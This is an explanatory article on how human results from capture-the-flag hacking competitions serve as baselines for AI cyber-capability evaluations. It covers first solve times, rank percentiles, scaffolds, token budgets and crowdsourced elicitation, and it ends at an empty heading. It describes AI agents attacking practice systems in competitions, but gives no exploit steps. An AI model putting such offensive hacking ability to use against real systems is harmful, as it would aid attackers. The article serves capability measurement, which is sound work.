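# Human baselines from hacking competitions in the measurement of AI cyber capability

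## What a human baseline is and what hacking competitions offer

A human baseline is a measurement or estimate of how well people perform a task, which evaluators compare with an AI model's performance. In cybersecurity, the tasks are mostly small hacking problems in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness planted in a program, a website or an encrypted message. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups give models these problems to judge how much a model could help an attacker, or what it could do on its own. Many of the human figures come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which teams solve security puzzles and prove each solution by finding a hidden string called the flag. Others come from trials in which researchers recruit people and time them.

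A model's score on a set of hacking tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how well humans do on them. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks. That percentage depends on which tasks were chosen as much as on the model. If thousands of students can solve the same 80%, the model gives an attacker little skill that was not already easy to find. If only a few dozen specialists can, the model gives many more people access to a rare skill.

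A competitor can solve a larger share of the challenges in one contest than in another and still rank lower relative to the field. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes how Anthropic entered its Claude models in public contests. At PicoCTF, a contest for high-school pupils, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges (78%) and came 297th among the 6,533 teams that solved at least one, inside the top 5%. In the same month it solved 19 of 20 (95%) at an event that set AI agents against people, but came 30th of 161, or about the top 19%. In April it entered PlaidCTF, a contest for experts, and solved nothing, as did about 70% of the teams there.

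Even so, evaluators often leave out the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) for models that work with images and text. It found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one report stated a time limit for the people it tested. The share in cybersecurity may differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, makes requests that could apply to other fields too. It asks developers to state how many people took part and how their conditions differed from the model's, or, if they have no human baseline, to justify the reference point they use instead.

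### How a capture-the-flag competition works

The most common format is the jeopardy CTF, named after the American quiz show with its board of categories and point values. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) found in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that more than 87% of 879 listed competitions used it. (In the main alternative, attack-defence, teams compete for control of the same machines, so a team's result depends on its opponents.) Organisers of a jeopardy event write a set of independent puzzles, which teams can attempt in almost any order. Each puzzle consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both.

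The puzzles fall into categories that recur from event to event. In cryptography, the player recovers a message or key from a faulty cipher. Web challenges involve getting past a website's defences, and reverse engineering involves working out what a program does without its source code. In forensics, the player recovers hidden or deleted information from a file, a disk or a recording of network traffic. In exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player tries to take control of a running program, usually on a remote machine. Puzzles that fit no other category go under "miscellaneous".

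Flags follow a published pattern, usually the name of the competition followed by a string in curly brackets, so players recognise them on sight. A computer can check a flag without a human judge, which is a large part of the appeal for people who test AI models. Organisers either fix the points for a challenge in advance or reduce them as more teams solve it, and some add a bonus for the first team to solve it.

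Most events last from one to a few days, and nearly three quarters take place online. Team members tend to divide the challenges by speciality and may hardly talk to each other. Some organisers cap team size, but Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that nobody can enforce a cap on people who play from home. Organisers may also release challenges in waves, which keeps players from leaving. A public leaderboard shows the standings throughout. According to CTFtime, AmateursCTF 2024, an online jeopardy event for high-school pupils with a top prize of $500, ran for four and a half days and drew 1,160 teams.

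CTFtime keeps a calendar of hacking competitions, their results, players' written solutions, and a yearly ranking of teams, but it doesn't host competitions itself. A team's rating combines its place, its points relative to the winner's, the number of teams that scored above zero, and the event's weight, which largely comes from a vote among teams. Only a team's ten best results in a year count. A high ranking therefore reflects how often a team entered heavily weighted events as well as how well it played.

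### What an event records

CTFtime's *json scoreboard feed* is the specification that organisers follow when they send results to the site. It has fields for each team's place, name and score and, for each challenge, the points and the time, to the second, at which the team solved it. An optional log lists every right and wrong submission. Anyone can use these fields to work out how many teams solved a challenge and in what order. If the release time is also known, they can calculate the first solve time, which is the time from a challenge's release until the first human team solves it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used first solve times to grade the difficulty of 40 competition tasks. Release times are not always on record. For one event that released challenges in waves, Zhang and colleagues had no list of which challenge came out when, and had to estimate.

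The feed doesn't record hours worked, the number of people on a challenge or the tools they used. If a flag arrives nine hours after release, one person may have worked on it for nine hours, or four people may have, or someone may have slept, opened the files in the ninth hour and finished in forty minutes. A missing solve is also ambiguous, because a team that worked on a challenge all night without solving it can look the same as a team that never opened it.

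Some platforms can measure solving time more precisely. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions, starts the clock when a participant first downloads the files or starts the server (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). This excludes the wait before anyone looks at the puzzle but still counts meals, sleep and work on other challenges.

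Team size complicates even comparisons between human teams. In *ctf glicko2*, niklasb recalculated the 2016 standings with a rating system from chess, but some teams had fielded vastly different numbers of players from one event to the next. To work around this, niklasb counted only the top teams at each event, assuming that they had at least been trying. Fuller data are rare. Janse van Rensburg and Baker studied 22 notable events closely and found detailed data for six.

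### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attempt a challenge it has to run as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a command line. Zhang and colleagues break each turn of the loop into three steps. First, the model reads its memory of the attempt so far and writes a command. Then the surrounding software runs the command on an isolated machine. Finally, the output goes into the memory. The loop ends when the agent submits a flag or reaches a limit.

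The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The limit is often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some evaluators cap spending in dollars instead, which has much the same effect.

The scaffold and the token budget both affect the score a great deal. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four scaffolds on the 17 new challenges of a university competition. It solved 3, 7, 11 or 12 of them, depending on the scaffold. The best evidence on budgets comes from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that frontier models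 complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Evaluators compare people with a model running in a particular scaffold on a particular budget. The people are also limited, by the competition's closing time, and the two limits rarely correspond.

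### Rank, length and scale differential

Calling a model "as good as a human hacker" may refer to any of three quantities. The first is rank, meaning which people or teams the model would beat on the same tasks. The second is length, meaning how long people take to do the tasks the model can do. Evaluators usually express this as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The third is the scale differential, the ratio of the work a model does to the work people do in the same time or for the same money, taking into account success rate, speed and number of copies.

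A hypothetical challenge shows how much the answers can differ. In a weekend competition, 400 teams score at least once. Late on Sunday the organisers release a reverse-engineering puzzle that depends on an obsolete file format, and 12 teams solve it. Researchers later hire specialists who know the format, who take 40 minutes on average and charge $90 an hour. An AI agent finds the flag in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt takes 20 minutes and costs $12.

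The agent looks very strong when ranked against the teams. Only 3% of them solved the puzzle, and an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The same success is modest if the measure is how long the puzzle takes a person, because it required rare knowledge but very little work. Solving it is no evidence that the agent could sustain work on a task that takes a person all day.

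The scale differential depends on what one holds fixed, such as time or money. Given a steady supply of similar puzzles, a specialist produces 1.5 flags an hour. One copy of the agent makes three attempts an hour and succeeds at one in ten, so it averages 0.3 flags an hour. With N copies, a success rate p, a human time h and an attempt time t, the ratio of the agent's output to the specialist's is N × p × h / t. This comes to 0.2 for one copy and 2 for ten copies. Per dollar, however, the agent gets half as much done as the specialist, because a flag costs $120 on average from the agent and $60 from the specialist.

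If the price of running the model falls to a tenth of what it was, the agent does five times as much per dollar as the specialist, while rank and length stay the same. If the puzzle is instead set in an invitational final where 25 of the 30 teams know the file format, the agent drops to an unremarkable rank, and the other two figures don't change.

Published results tend to give one of these quantities but only part of the others. In the university competition, Tang and colleagues report that the best agent would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours and using less than $100 of compute. These results give the agent's rank against players who had their own AI assistant, and the machine's side of the scale differential. Estimating the length of the tasks and the human side of that ratio would also require the hours that the players actually worked during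 the 24-hour event.

### Found and purpose-built baselines

A found baseline comes from a public event that would have taken place anyway. It costs almost nothing, since CTFtime offers its results as a free data export, and it can cover thousands of teams who had their own reasons to try hard. If an evaluator enters a model while the event is running, the challenges are new, so the answers cannot be in the model's training data. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for competing. The advantage fades once players publish their solutions, which CTF custom encourages.

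In an open competition, the evaluator gives up control over who the human participants are. Casual players compete alongside professionals, so Petrov and Volkov, who opened two public competitions to AI teams for the research group Palisade, had to ask which human entrants counted as experts. They still consider head-to-head results easier to interpret than benchmark scores, and more useful for policy. That seems right for ranking AI against people, provided that one knows who competed. Their case is weaker for measuring how long tasks take people, where the missing data on hours worked matters most.

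For a purpose-built baseline, evaluators recruit people of known background, set the conditions and time the work themselves. This measures working time directly, but it is slow and expensive, especially for the long tasks that matter most for strong models. The longest task in AISI's suite of self-contained hacking problems would take an expert 12 hours, so timing five experts on it would take 60 hours of skilled labour. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, and it has only a few human baselines for the six longest. AISI accepts that different experts might have been faster or slower, but it uses the baselines because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

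## First solve time as a measure of task difficulty

A first solve time is the time from a challenge's release until the first team solves it, so it measures only the fastest team's performance on one occasion. Zhang and colleagues used it to grade the tasks in Cybench because they considered the usual alternative, points, subjective. Two earlier collections of competition tasks relied on points, which organisers had set before anyone tried the challenges. Zhang and colleagues judged that a task with the highest difficulty rating in one of these collections, a university-level set, was comparable to a Cybench task that the first team solved in 45 minutes. The hardest Cybench tasks took the first team many hours.

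Another advantage of first solve time is that strong teams have a reason to hurry, which volunteers in a timed trial may lack. The first team to solve a task earns prestige and often extra points or a prize.

### How Cybench obtained its times

The tasks come from four competitions for professionals, whose records vary widely in quality. The team counts are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the solve times | Start of the clock |
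|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box (Cyber Apocalypse 2024) | 17 | 4,493 | Leaderboard timestamps of eight teams | Start of the event |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements | Release of each challenge |
| GlacierCTF (2023) | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements | Start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | More than 500 | Announcements by the organisers | Partly guessed |

Hack The Box didn't publish first solve times, but its website showed when each team had solved each challenge. Zhang and colleagues copied the timestamps of the eight teams that had solved every challenge and took the earliest for each one. Any of the other 4,485 teams may have solved a particular challenge sooner, so these 17 figures are upper limits on the true first solve times.

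SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF had better records. Each ran a Discord channel where an automatic message appeared when a challenge was first solved. GlacierCTF released all its challenges at once. SekaiCTF released its challenges in waves but announced the time of each release, so Zhang and colleagues could measure each solve time from the correct start.

HKCert was the event for which Zhang and colleagues had no list of release times, and its organisers posted announcements by hand. Thirty-two minutes into the event, the organisers announced that ten teams had solved a challenge called "Back to the Past". Cybench therefore lists it at 32 minutes, although the fastest team had probably finished earlier. The announcement for the other challenge, "MOTP", came 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event. A second wave of challenges had been released at the four-hour mark, and the organisers had classed MOTP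 as easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that it was part of that wave and entered 52 minutes. If MOTP was available from the start, the correct figure is more than five times as long.

That guess affected a headline result. For each model, the leaderboard on the Cybench website gives the longest first solve time among the tasks the model solved. In 2024, GPT-4o's figure for runs with step-by-step hints was 52 minutes, which came from MOTP. If Zhang and colleagues had made the other assumption about the waves, the same run would have counted as a success on a task of almost five hours. Many later results avoid the problem by accident because they use the version of Cybench in the testing framework Inspect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that this version has 39 tasks because it omits MOTP for licensing reasons.

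### From an 11-minute ceiling to a full score

First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks so that each doubling of the time within this range contains roughly the same number of them. They also calculated a score that weights each solved task by the base-2 logarithm of its first solve time in minutes. The easiest task has a weight of 1, an 11-minute task about 3.5, and the hardest about 10.5. Without the logarithm, the hardest task would count 747 times as much as the easiest. The weighting cut the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without hints, from 17.5% to 8.4%, but had little effect on how the models compared with one another.

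The 2024 experiment gave each of eight models one attempt at each task, with at most 15 turns of the agent loop. Without hints, the models between them solved 73% of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the tasks with longer times. Four models solved a task with an 11-minute first solve time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time was a strong indicator of how difficult a task is for an agent.

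Models have since passed that ceiling. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports that the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. Irregular warns that models may have seen public challenges in their training data, which can distort such scores. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing the tests and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was given in each of ten attempts. Anthropic had left out five tasks because of limits in its own infrastructure. It now considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

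Other recent scores are lower because they come from different models and testing conditions. *CT0* (2026) reports results on a subset of 33 tasks, with three attempts and a $40 limit per task. The model alias3 solved 28 and GPT-5.5 solved 27. The paper also shows that Cybench can still distinguish between models under tighter conditions. In a test that split the 40 tasks into 171 smaller steps and allowed a single attempt on a small budget, the strongest comparison model got 56.1% of the steps right.

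First solve time does not predict success for a model with a full score, because the model's success rate is the same on a task that took the fastest team four minutes as on one that took four hours. The times may still measure how hard the tasks are for people, but that depends on the statistical properties of a minimum, since first solve time is the shortest solve time among the teams.

### The fastest of many teams

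The more teams there are, the sooner the fastest one is likely to finish, even if no team is any better than before. Suppose each team has probability F(t) of solving a challenge within time t, and that the teams work independently. The chance that one team takes longer than t, or never solves it, is 1 − F(t). The chance that all n teams take longer than t is

(1 − F(t))ⁿ

This is also the probability that the first solve time exceeds t. Setting it to one half gives the median first solve time, at which F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n). For 100 teams, F(t) is 0.0069, so the median first solve time is the time within which about 0.7% of teams would finish. For 1,000 teams, it is the time within which about 0.07% would.

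Converting these percentages into minutes requires assuming a distribution of solve times, often the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If a challenge has a median of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, about two thirds of teams need between 1.5 and 11 hours. The fastest 0.7% lie at least 2.46 standard deviations below the median on that scale, so they finish within about 20 minutes (240 minutes × e^(−2.46)).

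| Teams that attempt the challenge | Typical first solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 54 minutes |
| 100 | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes |

The typical first solve time would be 12 minutes with 500 teams and about 6 minutes with 5,000. The same challenge could therefore fall above or below the 11-minute mark from 2024 depending only on how many teams competed. Chance also matters, because each challenge yields only one first solve time. With 100 teams, the first solve time for this challenge would be between 11 and 32 minutes in eight out of ten events.

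The spread of solve times is harder to correct for, because it can't be estimated from a single minimum. Times vary widely on puzzles that depend on one insight, which a lucky or well-read team may have at once and others may miss all weekend. They vary less on puzzles that need a lot of routine work, because no team can skip it. For example, a second, routine challenge with a median solve time of 2 hours and a sigma of 0.5 has a typical first solve time of 35 minutes in a field of 100 teams. First solve time would rank it as harder than the four-hour challenge, although an ordinary team finishes it in half the time.

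Assuming that all teams are alike exaggerates the effect of attendance on first solve times at real events. If 1,000 beginners join 20 professional teams, the beginners will rarely be first to solve a difficult challenge, so the minimum time will barely change. The relevant n is the number of teams that opened the challenge and could plausibly have solved it first, which attendance figures don't include. The Hack The Box times in Cybench are unusual because they are minimums over eight of the strongest teams in a field of thousands.

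Where organisers publish the full list of solves, an evaluator can reduce the problem by using the time by which a fixed share of the teams that tried, such as 5%, had succeeded. In the four-hour example this is about 46 minutes, whether 100 teams take part or 1,000. This measure still depends on what kind of people enter, and it requires a count of the teams that tried and failed, which organisers seldom have.

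### The solve times for "Empties"

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how GPT-5 performed in live competitions, including the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the hardest events of 2025. Of the 368 teams that scored any points in that round, 32 solved a cryptography challenge called "Empties". The fastest team took 25 minutes, while the median time was 5 hours and 52 minutes and the mean was 8 hours and 6 minutes. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes, over two requests.

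The median is 14 times the minimum, close to the ratio of 12 in the invented example with 100 teams. So an evaluator could correctly say either that GPT-5 Pro was 40% slower than the best human team or that it was ten times as fast as the median team that succeeded. A reader would get a very different impression of the model depending on which comparison they saw.

Even the median solve time makes the field look faster than it was, because it covers only the 9% of scoring teams that found the flag. The other 336 teams have no solve time. If one counted them as slower than every team that succeeded, the median team would not have solved the challenge during the event.

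The figures also suggest that the winner was exceptional rather than an ordinary team that got lucky. The mean is only about 1.4 times the median, which in a lognormal distribution corresponds to a sigma of about 0.8. The fastest of 32 teams drawn from that distribution would typically need about 70 minutes, but the actual winner needed 25. This is only a rough check, because the end of the competition cut off the slowest attempts and so made the times look less spread out. Still, it fits the suspicion that first solve times come from a small elite whose speed is a poor guide to everyone else's.

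### Elapsed time and working time

Reworr and colleagues measured the human times for "Empties" from when the organisers published the task. Like first solve times, these are therefore elapsed times, which include any time not spent working on the task.

Solve times can be much longer when counted from the start of the event than from when a participant first launches a challenge. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) analyses a contest with 11 challenges in attacking AI systems, in which 217 participants solved at least one. Of these, 68 got their first flag more than 24 hours after the event started, but only 11 took that long after first launching a challenge, because most of the 68 had started late. The median time from first launch to first flag was about 19 minutes.

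Comparisons with AI models can be badly misleading if they treat elapsed time as working time. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of similar challenges, reports that human operators took an average of 2,439.9 hours to solve one of them. That is over three months of continuous work, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, so the figure can hardly be working time. For an easier challenge, which 82% of the humans solved, the human average was 41.6 hours, while AI models took about a minute. The paper takes such contrasts as evidence that agents are often orders of magnitude more efficient. The agents may well be much faster, but if the human times include sleep and other work, the ratio is a poor measure of how much faster.

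An AI's recorded time can also differ from the time it spent working. Claude came 30th of 161 in the contest between AI agents and people, but the person running Claude started it 32 minutes late, and the competition clock counted the delay. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Several copies of Claude also worked on different challenges at once, as members of a human team do.

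Using elapsed time probably distorts the first solve times of easy tasks very little. If a team submits a flag two minutes after release, someone must have started the challenge almost immediately and worked without a break. A team that took 24 hours and 54 minutes could have slept and solved other challenges first. Hack The Box and GlacierCTF started the clock for every challenge at the beginning of the event, so the time for a hard challenge that teams left until last includes the time they spent on all the earlier ones. SekaiCTF released challenges in waves, which would have reduced this extra time for the later challenges.

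A first solve time can underestimate how long an expert would work on a task, because it comes from the fastest team, which may have had several people on the problem. It can also overestimate it, because it includes time when nobody was working. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. The first is likely to be larger for short tasks, but it isn't clear which is larger for tasks that take many hours.

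### Ranking tasks and measuring hours

First solve time is easier to defend as a way of ranking tasks than as a way of measuring them in hours. Collecting it only requires copying timestamps. It is based on what competitors did, and for 38 of the 40 tasks in Cybench nobody had to guess the start time. The ranking is also fairly robust if the range of tasks is wide enough. In the lognormal example, having ten times as many teams halves the first solve time. First solve times in Cybench span nine and a half doublings, so an error of one doubling may swap tasks with similar times but won't place one of the easiest tasks among the hardest.

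First solve time also proved predictive in 2024, when it separated the tasks that models could sometimes solve from those they couldn't. The set-up may explain part of that result. The agent had 15 turns and could remember only the last three, so it would have struggled with any task that needed a long series of steps, even if it could do each step. First solve time may therefore have predicted which tasks were too long for that agent as much as which were too hard for the models.

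Later evidence is less favourable. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested an open model for programming and three comparable models on all 40 Cybench tasks, with ten attempts at each. The models solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the tasks. The report notes that Cybench's difficulty labels, which are based on how fast people solved each task, "do not always reflect AI model performance". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls human completion times in general "inexact predictors", including those of experts whom AISI timed itself, because AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes some that people find hard. AISI still uses these times because they allow it to draw trends. Better data on people would not remove the mismatch, because the tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models.

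Reading the figures as hours of human work is riskier, and errors can carry over into other estimates. Peters (2025) used the first solve times in Cybench, most of them unchanged, to estimate how long its tasks take people. These were the study's only task times taken from competition records. Peters then used Cybench tasks as reference points for AI-assisted estimates of how long the tasks in two other competition collections would take. If the Cybench figures are too short, the others probably are as well. Peters accepted this criticism and agreed that it might help explain why the study's time horizons were so much shorter than those other researchers had found for software engineering.

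It is also unclear how a winning team compares with a professional at work. Competitors practise on types of puzzle that recur from event to event and keep code from earlier events, which makes them faster than a competent professional without that practice. On the other hand, some of the best professionals may never enter. The size of each effect is unknown, so there is no standard factor for converting a first solve time into an ordinary expert's working time. Even among the teams that solved "Empties", the median time was 14 times the fastest.

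Peters had hoped to collect submission times from the competitions' websites, but most of the old pages were gone or inaccessible, and the creators of the task collections didn't reply to requests. In *extending cyber task horizons* (November 2025), Peters announced a plan to pay a security expert to estimate the times instead, and to reconcile those estimates with first solve times where they exist.

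## A model's rank among human teams

An evaluator who enters a model in a competition can compare it with every team on the scoreboard, whereas a first solve time compares it only with the fastest team. The comparison also needs no estimate of how long anyone worked. Reports usually turn the model's place into a percentage. A model in r-th place on the scoreboard is in the top r/N of a field of N teams, so "top 5%" means that r/N is about 0.05. The percentage therefore depends partly on N, which the report's writer chooses.

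### Registered teams and scoring teams

Many teams sign up for a competition and never score, so a model's percentile rank depends on whether those teams are counted. In March 2025 an agent called CAI came 20th in AI vs. Humans, an event that Palisade organised with Hack The Box. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge, which puts CAI in the top 5% of registered teams or the top 13% of scoring teams. A week later it came 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, placing in the top 11% of registered teams or the top 22% of scoring teams. The table adds two 2025 results from Anthropic and from Reworr and colleagues.

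| Event | Entrant | Place | Share of registered teams | Share of scoring teams | Registered teams with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 20th | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 | 61% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859th | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 | 51% |
| PicoCTF | Claude | 297th | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 | 38% |
| ASIS CTF qualifier | GPT-5 | 25th | Top 3.5% of 715 | Top 6.8% of 368 | 49% |

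In these events, dividing by the number of registered teams improves the agent's percentage by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. This factor depends only on how many teams failed to score, not on the agent's performance.

An agent that finds a single flag ranks above every registered team that found none. At Cyber Apocalypse, one of Palisade's own agents solved 2 of the 62 challenges and came 3,199th. It finished ahead of 61% of all registered teams, but only 20% of the teams that scored.

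The right denominator is the number of teams that tried, including those that solved nothing, but a scoreboard seldom separates these from teams that never took part. The percentage among teams that tried lies somewhere between the two figures. In a beginners' contest, where almost anyone who tries can find one flag, it is probably close to the figure for scoring teams. At an expert event such as PlaidCTF, where most teams solved nothing, counting only scoring teams would leave out many serious attempts.

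News reports also give percentages without the totals they were calculated from. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported that six AI teams had faced about 150 human teams at AI vs. Humans, and that the best AI team, CAI, had finished in the top 5%. A reader who combined the two figures would put CAI in about eighth place. In March 2026, SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* repeated Tenzai's claim that its agent had outperformed more than 99% of human participants across several competitions. If half of the registered teams never scored, as at Cyber Apocalypse, the top 1% of registered teams is the top 2% of scoring teams.

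The word "participants" is also a problem, because scoreboards mostly rank teams. Reworr and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of humans at ASIS CTF, but that figure is based on 368 teams. Beating a team of five is different from beating five people who each play alone.

### Challenges that suited the agents

AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov wanted to make it easy for AI teams to compete, so they used only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve without contacting a remote server. To set the difficulty, they tested one of their own agents on older tasks and aimed for a level at which it would solve about half. In the competition, that agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges, and four of the seven agents in their results solved 19.

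Choosing challenges in this way affects an agent's rank as well as its score. A human team with a strong web specialist had nothing for that person to do. The challenges were also easy enough for the best teams to finish them all. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20, so an agent with 19 flags could rank no higher than 20th.

Among teams with equal scores, the faster team ranked higher. CAI came 20th, a lightly adapted version of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code came 21st, FCT came 30th and Imperturbable came 33rd, all with 19 flags. The difference between the top 13% and the top 21% of scoring teams was therefore due only to speed, not to how much the agents solved.

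Cyber Apocalypse was a harder test because Palisade added an AI track to an existing contest, whose 62 challenges were more varied. CAI solved 20 of them. The Claude Code agent, which had finished one place behind CAI the week before, solved 5 and came 2,496th. Petrov and Volkov explain that their scaffold couldn't interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required, so some 40 challenges were out of reach regardless of the model's ability. CAI's result is more informative, and it also provided data for an estimate that the agents could handle tasks that take a median participant about an hour.

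The scaffold also affected rank in other competitions, where the software had no such obvious gap. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) entered picoCTF 2024 with an agent that could look up technical knowledge and use interactive tools. It ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, while an earlier framework from New York University ranked in the top 47.2%. Tang and colleagues compared four scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third with the two general-purpose scaffolds, well ahead of where it would have placed with the two that researchers had built specifically for CTFs.

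### Conflicting accounts of the same event

Published reports of the AI vs. Humans competition differ on how many AI teams took part. Petrov and Volkov list seven, four of which solved 19 challenges. Hack The Box counts eight, five of which solved 19. Anthropic also counts eight, and places Claude fourth among them and 30th overall. In Petrov and Volkov's list, the AI team in 30th place overall is third among the AI teams.

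These figures would be consistent if Palisade's list omits one agent that solved 19 challenges and finished somewhere between 22nd and 29th. Anthropic also estimates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Those two ranks are still inconsistent, because CAI came 20th and an agent that overtook it should have come 20th or better.

Palisade and Anthropic also report different numbers of scoring teams, 158 and 161, but the difference hardly changes any percentage. A more serious discrepancy concerns the size of the human field. Hack The Box says the agents competed against 403 human teams, whereas Petrov and Volkov give 403 as the total number of registrations and count only 152 human teams that scored. *Skill or Shortcut*, a later white paper from CyLab Academy, repeats the figure of 403 human teams. Anyone who relies on it will think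 the agents outplayed well over 300 human teams, when most of those teams never found a flag.

### The time of the reading

An agent's rank can also change a great deal during an event. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an account of CAI's competition record, reports that CAI ranked sixth overall during the first three hours of AI vs. Humans. Its operators then paused it, with 19 flags captured. It finished 20th, so another 14 teams must have passed it later by solving the last challenge. Both ranks are correct, but a developer would naturally prefer to quote the higher one.

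GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS qualifier but finished 25th, and Claude fell from 4th to 39th in an invitational contest run by Airbnb. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that CAI had 2,900 points two hours into a 2025 competition on industrial control systems, when the leading team had 7,300, but briefly took the lead during the next five hours. CAI finished in the top ten.

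The likely explanation is that agents quickly solve the challenges they can and then stall, while people keep working. An early rank mostly reflects speed, while the final rank depends more on which challenges a team can solve at all. A late start therefore does little to lower an agent's final rank unless speed decides ties. Claude started 32 minutes late at AI vs. Humans and lost no flags as a result, but Anthropic calculated that the delay lowered its rank by eight places because so many teams finished with the same score.

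### The people operating the agent

Some entries attributed to a model involved a person throughout. To enter GPT-5 in three competitions, Reworr and colleagues either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. This help was modest, and a short program could probably have provided it. Still, the ranking reflects the combined work of GPT-5 and a person who carried files back and forth and could tell when an answer had failed.

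Such help doesn't always improve the result. At PicoCTF, one of Anthropic's researchers spent part of the contest typing challenges into a chat window and discussing them with Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude progressed most slowly during this time. It did far better when it had direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. Claude's 297th place therefore reflects several set-ups, and it might have placed higher if Anthropic had used the best one from the start.

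A model's rank is particularly difficult to interpret when the entrants don't face the same task. In February and March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in two rounds of a college contest in which teams defend a network while the organisers attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 in the qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional final. In the qualifier, however, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, and in the final Claude didn't have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras. Claude also had disadvantages. For the qualifier, the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated tool. In the final, it never managed to log on to one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text. A human team would have ignored the animation, but it filled Claude's working memory each time, and Claude lost track of what it had been doing.

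### Crowdsourced elicitation

Palisade ran its two events partly because a poor scaffold can make a model seem less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, and evaluators usually do it in-house. Petrov and Volkov give examples of published scores that were far too low. One early study reported that models solved up to 40% of InterCode-CTF, a beginner-level set of challenges. Researchers at Palisade raised this to 92% with the same model, GPT-4o, after five weeks of work on the agent. In a Google project, changes to the agent raised the success rate on one type of memory-error task in a Meta test from 5% to 100%.

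In crowdsourced elicitation, outside teams compete for a prize by trying to get the best performance from AI. Palisade offered $7,500. It invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. It also invited two leading AI companies and three researchers, and one company and one researcher took part. The start-up behind CAI and several individuals volunteered without being invited.

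CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent, while Imperturbable's developer spent 17, mainly adjusting prompts. Palisade's Claude Code entry was a standard product with instructions for solving CTF challenges. Despite the difference in effort, all three agents solved 19 challenges at AI vs. Humans, though CAI was faster.

The case for outside teams is stronger at Cyber Apocalypse. If only Palisade's agents had competed, the best AI result would have been 5 flags and 2,496th place. CAI captured 20 flags, so Palisade's result alone would have severely underestimated what AI could do, although a missing feature that Palisade knew about explains much of the difference. Petrov and Volkov conclude that prizes of this kind could complement in-house testing, and suggest that hundreds of existing competitions could host AI tracks each year.

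That seems a sensible use of a small budget, but the result depends on which teams enter. Only two AI teams, one of them Palisade, entered the second event. Developers with better agents may have had no interest in a share of $7,500, and most start-ups evidently had none. An AI's best rank in such a contest is therefore a lower bound on what the available models could do.

### Casual opponents and elite fields

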